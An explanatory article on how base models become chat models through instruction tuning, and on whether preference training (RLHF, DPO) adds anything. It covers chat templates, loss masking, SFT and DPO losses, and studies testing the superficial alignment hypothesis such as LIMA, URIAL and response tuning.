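# What instruction tuning teaches a chat model about format and refusal, and whether preference training is needed after it

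## Base models, instruction tuning and preference training

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain a network on a very large body of general text, most of it from the web, to produce a *base model*. They then train the base model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, a step called *instruction tuning* or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many developers then add *preference training*, in which the model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse response to the same prompt.

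Users expect a chat model to answer in the right form, produce machine-readable output when asked, and decline some requests. A developer can teach all of this by example, so why also train the model on preference comparisons? In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) recalls that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase after ChatGPT appeared. He thinks the evidence has gone against it. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "enough" means and on what each training stage does to the model.

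### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to make each next token in the training text more probable. It does not specifically favour answers to questions. Questions on web pages often appear in lists of other questions, so a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This example is an illustration from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the web version of Lambert's RLHF Book, not a recorded output.

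Recorded outputs look much the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints several from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. Given a question about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point but did not select among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half of the time. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a larger and later base model, behaves similarly. When Lambert gave it the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an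 executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

None of this is good evidence that the model lacks the ability to answer. Ouyang and colleagues themselves warn that their samples understate GPT-3, because nobody had prompted it into a question-answering mode, which a few worked examples ahead of the question can do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the ground that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That is an argument from a small budget, and it leaves open which abilities were already there. (The stronger claim that a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and only a format afterwards, is the superficial alignment hypothesis.)

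### The chat template and the loss mask

To get a conversation out of a text predictor, developers format the messages with a *chat template*, a fixed pattern that turns them into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark who speaks and where each turn ends. The usual roles are system (background instructions from whoever deploys the model), user and assistant. A common template, derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, turns a one-question conversation into the following sequence.

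| Order | Piece of the sequence | Counts in the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Marker that opens a turn, with the role name "user" | No |
| 2 | What is the capital of France? | No |
| 3 | Marker that ends the turn | No |
| 4 | Marker that opens a turn, with the role name "assistant" | No |
| 5 | The capital of France is Paris. | Yes |
| 6 | Marker that ends the turn | Yes |

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. *Prompt masking* leaves the first four pieces out of the loss. The model still conditions on those tokens when it predicts the answer, but no gradient trains it to predict them. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject that the model learns how to respond but not how to ask.

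The last row, the marker that ends the turn, teaches the model to stop. After "Paris." a base model would put its probability on whatever tends to follow such a sentence on the web, such as another sentence about Paris. In the training sequence, the next token is the end marker, and because it counts in the loss, each example makes it slightly more probable after a complete answer. When someone later uses the model, the software builds the sequence up to the fourth piece, lets the model generate from there, and stops sampling once the model produces the end marker. If a developer masked that final marker by mistake, these examples would not train the model to stop.

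The RLHF Book includes a small exercise that shows the change. It trains the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, from the Allen Institute for AI, on No Robots, a dataset of roughly 10,000 human-written samples, and prints responses to fixed prompts every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops. The exercise is a sanity check for students and has no control group, but it suggests how little training this part of the behaviour takes.

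When a conversation has several assistant turns, a developer can compute the loss on only the final one or on all of them, masking the rest of the text. A developer who chooses the final turn can still train on every reply by splitting a conversation with *N* assistant replies into *N* examples, each ending at a different reply.

Templates differ between model families, and small mismatches between a template and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) can break training. Older templates also have trouble with tool calls, because escaped characters and unclear boundaries make it hard to tell where a call ends. OpenAI released a newer format, Harmony, with its gpt-oss models. Harmony divides the assistant's output into channels for reasoning, tool calls and the reply the user reads.

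### The SFT loss

Write the whole serialised conversation as tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The SFT loss on that conversation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives token $s_t$ after all the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the others. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at 0.99 it adds about 0.01.

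This is the pretraining loss when every $m_t$ is 1. SFT differs from pretraining in its data, its mask and its gentler settings. OLMo 2, for example, used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The formula has no term for a bad response. Alternatives to the given answer lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one, and the loss does not distinguish an alternative that is nearly as good from one that is terrible.

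A low value for this loss is also an unreliable guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples rose after the first pass, but further passes improved people's ratings of the responses. They chose their final SFT model by its score from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so preference data influenced even the SFT-only model used as a baseline in that project.

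### From FLAN and T0 to InstructGPT

The term "instruction tuning" dates from 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started with a base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 existing research datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction. To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested each cluster with a model that had not trained on any of its datasets. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt.

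When the FLAN researchers fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions, performance on unseen tasks was substantially worse, so practice at many tasks did not account for the gain. On seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its own base model on only three. Instruction tuning therefore helped mainly where the request differed from plain continuation. It made performance on unseen tasks worse in models of 8 billion parameters and below, but chat models of that size are now common, so this result does not hold as a general rule. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported similar gains for a model called T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. Neither project used preference pairs.

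Ouyang and colleagues (2022) combined the familiar three steps to train InstructGPT on general instructions, following earlier work on summarisation. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
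3. On about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave to the responses.

Contractors preferred the final model to the one from the first step, but the first step alone was enough to make a usable product. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers trying an earlier InstructGPT, deployed in January 2021, which had learned from demonstrations alone. In the 2022 training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first, even for potentially harmful requests, and left refusals to later work.

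### Preference training with a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). For the prompt "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue", one response might be that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, and another that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator marks the first as chosen, and nobody has to write an ideal response.

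The *reward model* is usually a copy of the SFT model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ at $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs:

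$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights toward responses that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

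The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over responses is from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift away from the responses on which the reward model is accurate, toward strange ones that happen to score well.

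In InstructGPT, the SFT model generated most of the responses that contractors compared, provided the starting weights for both the reward model and the final model, and served as the reference model. Preference training of this kind therefore builds on instruction tuning rather than replacing it.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same objective with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

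$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Now put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stand for the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of a response. The DPO loss is then

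$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols are as follows.

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$.
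- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the tie to the reference model, as in the reinforcement-learning objective.
- $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the reward-model loss.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $h_\theta$ is zero for every response and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. SFT instead trains the model to raise the probability of the response it is given.

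The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. If the SFT model that generated the pairs is unavailable, they recommend first training the reference model to reproduce the chosen responses, which amounts to a round of SFT. The method spread a few months after publication, once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate.

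In PPO, a reward model scores responses that the model being trained has just generated, so the data is *on-policy*. Plain DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, all of which may come from other sources.

### Rewards from a program

Preference training is often followed by another kind of training that is easy to confuse with it, since it also uses reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training chat models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this method. RLVR keeps the reinforcement-learning objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This is a program that can, for example, check the final answer to a mathematics problem or count the paragraphs when an instruction asks for exactly three.

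RLVR therefore needs no annotators or response pairs, since the program can score each response on its own. It works only where someone can write a check, which is possible for a good deal of format compliance but much less of tone. In the Tulu 3 recipe, RLVR came after preference training, but that order is not essential. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for correct answers and output format, without any SFT beforehand.

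The algorithm alone does not identify the kind of training. Developers use PPO for both kinds, which differ in the source of the reward. In *rejection sampling*, a reward model picks the best of several responses, and developers then run ordinary SFT on the selected responses. The loss is the SFT loss, but the selection carries information from human comparisons.

### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that a chat model needs preference training can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

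Saying that preference training is needed for a behaviour can mean that the behaviour does not appear without it (*needed for appearance*). For example, a single model that declines a dangerous request after training only on demonstrations would refute the claim that such models never do.

A weaker claim is that SFT produces the behaviour but not well enough, so preference training is *needed for quality*. After SFT, a model might refuse dangerous requests but also refuse too many harmless ones that resemble them. Such claims need to define what counts as good enough, and they are hard to settle conclusively because a shortfall may only mean that nobody has yet assembled the right demonstrations. Lambert takes a position of this kind, crediting instruction tuning with the basic question-and-answer format and calling preference training crucial for efforts "where absolute performance matters".

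If a model can reach the required standard with or without preference training, but doing so costs less with it, preference training is *needed for cost*. Rafailov and colleagues observe that judgments of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But preference training can take more computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and the reinforcement-learning stage took 60, about twelve times as much, though pretraining had taken 3,640. The SFT and reinforcement-learning figures don't include the cost of contractors.

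SFT has also become much cheaper since 2022, because developers can now have a strong existing model write the demonstrations instead of paying people to do it. The Tulu 3 team did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models had been through preference training, so a model trained only on their responses may still pick up some of what they learned from comparisons, even though it is not trained on any comparisons itself.

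## Learning to answer in the chat format

In its narrowest sense, format compliance means taking the assistant's turn, sounding like an assistant addressing a user, and stopping. It doesn't cover explicit demands on form, such as word counts, and a reply can comply fully and still be wrong. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) makes much the same distinction when it treats the tone of a response as a formatting problem, separate from anything a knowledge test would measure.

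Models learn to answer in the chat format from very little training. The usual explanation is that the base model can already do everything the task requires, and tuning only selects one writing style from the many in its pretraining text. If that holds for all of a chat model's behaviour, and not just its style, preference training has very little to add.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

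Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave this explanation its name and its usual wording. It has two premises and a consequence.

1. A model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining".
2. Alignment, meaning the training that comes afterwards, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users.
3. A rather small set of examples should therefore be enough.

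If the premises are true, a small set of examples should be enough, but the experiment's success with few examples does not show that the premises are true. A model might learn something new from 1,000 examples, and people who compare responses by reading them might not notice that a capability is missing.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens) with the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss and no preference pairs. The researchers took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from a research dataset, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. The requests varied widely, but the responses had a consistent style. The researchers filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, changed the wikiHow opening "This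 article" to "The following answer", and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question. They also added a special token to mark the end of each utterance. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out text got worse while the responses got better, so they chose the final checkpoint by hand.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57% of the time. In a separate check of 50 responses, 44 met the prompt's requirements and half were excellent.

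These comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the rival products differed from LIMA in base model, training data and training method. The only baseline that shared LIMA's base model was LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. LIMA beat it, which is evidence about the choice of demonstrations. Nobody added a preference stage to LIMA and compared the two versions. Zhou and colleagues also concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response.

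LIMA is a fairly clean test of whether the chat format can appear without preference training. People wrote the responses, so the model was not copying the output of a preference-trained one. Human comparisons still had some influence, because LIMA used the top-voted answer to each Stack Exchange question and required a score of at least 10.

Multi-turn conversation did need examples of its own. LIMA was first trained on 1,000 good single-turn examples, and in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test is small, but the drop in failures is large. It fits the idea that the model could already keep track of a conversation and needed examples showing that it should,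 but the single-turn examples had not been enough.

More examples of the same kind did not make responses more helpful, at least by ChatGPT's grades. Those grades stayed flat for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the amount of Stack Exchange training data increased 16-fold.

### Which tokens change

If tuning mostly selects a format, a tuned model and its base model should disagree mainly on words related to format. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this one token at a time. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

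Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model agreed with the chat model on most of the informative words, including "Chihuahua". The shifted tokens were largely words such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used to apologize or refuse. The two models disagreed most at the start of a response, and the disagreement faded quickly. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could finish the answer fluently on its own.

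Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and preference training, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct went through only SFT. Yet all three differed from their base models at a similarly small share of positions and on similar words. This suggests that SFT alone may account for much of the shift, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

The base model had help in this test because, at every position, it was continuing text the chat model had already written. The test therefore shows that the two models agree *given a chat-style beginning*. Changing a small share of tokens can also change a response substantially. In a response of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the first word of a refusal. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess, where a weak engine might choose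 the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change could still be very hard.

Measurements inside the network are ambiguous in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that SFT left a model's internal activations almost parallel to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. When he decomposed the same activations into sparse, more interpretable features, the similarity fell as low as 0.56. The model was already instruction-tuned, so these figures describe further SFT, not the step from base model to chat model.

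### A prompt in place of training

If a base model lacks only a cue about format, a prompt that supplies the cue should make it behave like a chat model. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing the model's weights, using a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL that contains general instructions for an assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six aspects, such as helpfulness and clarity. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, and the official chat model scored 4.67. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, below its chat version's 4.47 but above the 2.90 it scored with only a plain template.

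URIAL involves no training on preference comparisons, but its prompt draws on them indirectly. Lin and colleagues restyled the example answers because people tended to like the way ChatGPT wrote. They adopted its frequent use of numbered lists, which they presume came from a reward model trained on human feedback.

URIAL's scores were also less impressive on MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers to a question and to a follow-up from 1 to 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that the prompt was competitive on first questions but fell well behind on follow-ups. On first questions, it beat the official tuned version for two base models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the GPT-4 that OpenAI released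 in March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03. URIAL's examples are all single-turn, so it has the same weakness LIMA had before 30 dialogues were added to its training data. Adding two-turn examples to the prompt partly helped, raising the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

Zhao and colleagues then found that URIAL's success depended partly on how the model's tokens were chosen, which had little to do with its examples. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens already used. Under those settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples dropped when tokens were sampled more randomly, whereas the tuned version did about equally well under every setting. So the base model's most probable continuation was often already an assistant-like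 answer, and tuning made such answers probable enough for ordinary sampling to produce them too.

Adding more examples to the prompt raised scores until they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. The official models in this comparison may have had far more data and a preference stage, so the remaining gap does not show how much SFT alone contributes. A fairer test gave prompting and SFT the same examples, from 3 up to 4,000 of them. With good data, the two were almost equal on first questions, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups, where prompting did worse than leaving the base model alone.

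### Training on answers without questions

Removing the questions from URIAL's three examples and leaving only the answers made almost no difference. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on first questions with the answers alone and 6.99 with both. With the questions alone it scored 5.90, lower than with no examples. If the model only needs to see what answers look like, training might work the same way.

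Hewitt and colleagues tried it on the version of the LIMA data with 30 dialogues. Instruction tuning fits $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response given its instruction. In *response tuning*, they kept the chat template but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the training examples contained information only about $p(y)$, meaning what responses look like in general and where they end. They then compared each model with one tuned on the full instruction-response pairs, using another language model as judge and correcting for length. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

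Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) used nearly the same method, training on an assistant marker and a response with no user turn. It likewise found that the models could process instructions they had never trained on.

Neither restatements of the instruction in the responses nor the words "user" and "assistant" in the template explain the result. Fewer than 10% of the LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, and approximately removing the restatements left the result unchanged. With the meaningless labels "A" and "B" in place of "user" and "assistant", the model still won 41.8% of the time.

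Hewitt and colleagues' own explanation rests on what they call the response ranking capability. Take two instructions with their proper responses, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$. A model has the capability for this pair if

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

that is, if it gives the right answer more probability than a good answer to some other question. Guessing would succeed half of the time. Llama-2-7B succeeded in 80.4% of cases before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. So a base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may well rate that recipe above a letter of resignation, and simply rate "Give me a recipe for cake" above both. Response tuning makes answers of every kind more probable, and the ranking that the model already has then picks out the right one.

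Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single narrow task and then asked it general questions. Their work undermines the assumption, still present in that account, that the model must see a good range of answers. The table gives win rates against the same base model tuned on the full LIMA pairs.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
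| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

A model tuned only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. A model tuned on maths solutions gave ordinary answers to most questions but tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions did. The exception was a model tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a game of chess.

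The last row involves no training at all. The researchers multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a factor from a small rule-based model and rescaled the results to sum to one:

$$p_a(w \mid s) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid s)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid s)}{Z(s)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, $s$ is the text so far and $Z(s)$ is the rescaling factor. One rule steadily raises the probability of the end marker as the response gets longer. Another penalises tokens that the response has already used. A third applies a fixed adjustment to 15 tokens, for example making "I" and "We" less likely because base models often began mistaken refusals with them. Removing the end-marker rule reduced the win rate the most, from 24.4% to 10.4%, which suggests that ending responses at the right point accounts for a good part of the difference between a base model and a passable chat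 model on this measure.

A model that wins only 24% of comparisons against a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples is not a good assistant. The researchers print three sample outputs from the rule-based version and consider only one of them a really good answer. The base models may also have already seen instruction data, since developers increasingly mix it into pretraining, and there is no guarantee that Llama 2's pretraining data excluded it. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and the results with OLMo led to similar conclusions. This makes contamination a less likely explanation, though ordinary web text also contains many questions with answers.

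### Style levels off before accuracy does

All of these tests reward responses that look right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead scored tasks that have correct answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance improved roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each curve. If $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.15. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy cannot pass 100%, but it had not stopped after 1,000 examples.

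The researchers then sorted the wrong answers from Llama 3 models by type of error. Training responses for the mathematics and multi-step questions followed a set pattern of sub-questions with answers, then a delimiter, then the final answer. GPT-4o checked each wrong response for departures from this pattern and, separately, for faulty reasoning. Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for the multi-step questions. These results concern the format of a specific task, not the chat format in general, but they are the most direct measurement of how learning a format differs from learning to reason.

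A second comparison casts doubt on how the earlier studies measured quality. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, using the wording of the original LIMA evaluation, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, it did favour the more accurate model. A flat curve of helpfulness grades, like the one from the LIMA experiment, may therefore mean only that the responses had stopped looking better.

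It is less clear whether this refutes the first premise. The base model may have lacked the reasoning ability, or it may have had it but applied it badly until training made it reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities and call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

### Isolating the superficial part

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define the superficial part of tuning by where in the network the change happens, so measuring it does not depend on reading the responses. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and its output layer, a matrix $W$, turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything that computes $h$ in a Llama 2 base model and trained only an adjustment $\Delta W$, so that the scores $(W + \Delta W)h$ would reproduce the predictions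 of Llama-2-chat as closely as possible. They count whatever the adjustment can recover as superficial, because it changes how the model chooses words without changing how it processes the text.

On average, the adjustment recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. It recovered the entire gain on tests of toxic and unsafe responses. It closed nearly the whole gap between the base and chat models in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where they differ most, but less of the gap in later tokens.

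In one example, a problem asks for the total price of three lots of pastries. The base model adds up the unit prices, ignores the quantities and gets $203. With the adjusted output layer, the model opens with "To find the total cost", sets out a line for each item and gets all three multiplications right, but then adds $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model follows a similar layout and gets the correct total, $694. Here the layout alone helped a good deal with the mathematics, because writing out the steps makes a correct answer more likely. Format and capability are therefore less separate than the hypothesis implies.

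Llama-2-chat had both SFT and preference training, and the experiment does not separate their contributions to the remaining 42% of the mathematics gain.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to confine superficial knowledge to the output layer. They ask instead how much information one must add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the conditional complexity as the length of the shortest sufficient program:

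$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program $P_\theta$ can use the model and standard Python libraries without adding to its length, but everything else it needs counts. It might contain a prompt, some training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a set of small weight changes. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it. LIMA's 1,000 examples and URIAL's prompt are two ways to write a short program, so they can be compared by length.

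Nobody can compute the true minimum program length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked. They used the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, all taken from the end of the first pretraining stage. Without a program, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

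Gaining the last few points required far longer programs. With a program of about 151 kilobytes, the largest Olmo 3 reached only 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. SmolLM3 did not plateau on the same problems until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence, since small additions can produce a large first jump, as in LIMA, while performance keeps rising with more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

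The researchers also compared checkpoints from before and after post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. The best score they could get from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions whose results code can check. The length of program required changed more. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Some of this improvement may come from direct practice, because the post-training data for both models included the training sets for these two tests.

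Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their results as support for the hypothesis, and the results do support it as they define it. But they decline to specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count. Their version describes a trade-off between program length and performance, which makes it more precise than the original claim but also harder to refute.

### Format and capability come apart

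The hypothesis holds up well for the chat format. Base models can already match answers to questions, a few hundred to a thousand demonstrations make them do it dependably, and cruder interventions partly work. The main qualification is that the demonstrations must include conversations for the model to be able to hold one. None of this requires preference pairs, so preference training is not needed, in the sense of *needed for appearance*, for a model to take its turn, sound like an assistant and stop.

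Whether the first premise holds for capability depends on how capability is defined. If a capability is something that a suitable short program could bring out of the model, pretraining supplies most of it. If it is what the model does reliably when a user asks, the premise fails, because accuracy keeps improving long after the model has learned the format. This doesn't show that preference training is needed, since the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured came entirely from more SFT.

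## Following format instructions and producing structured output

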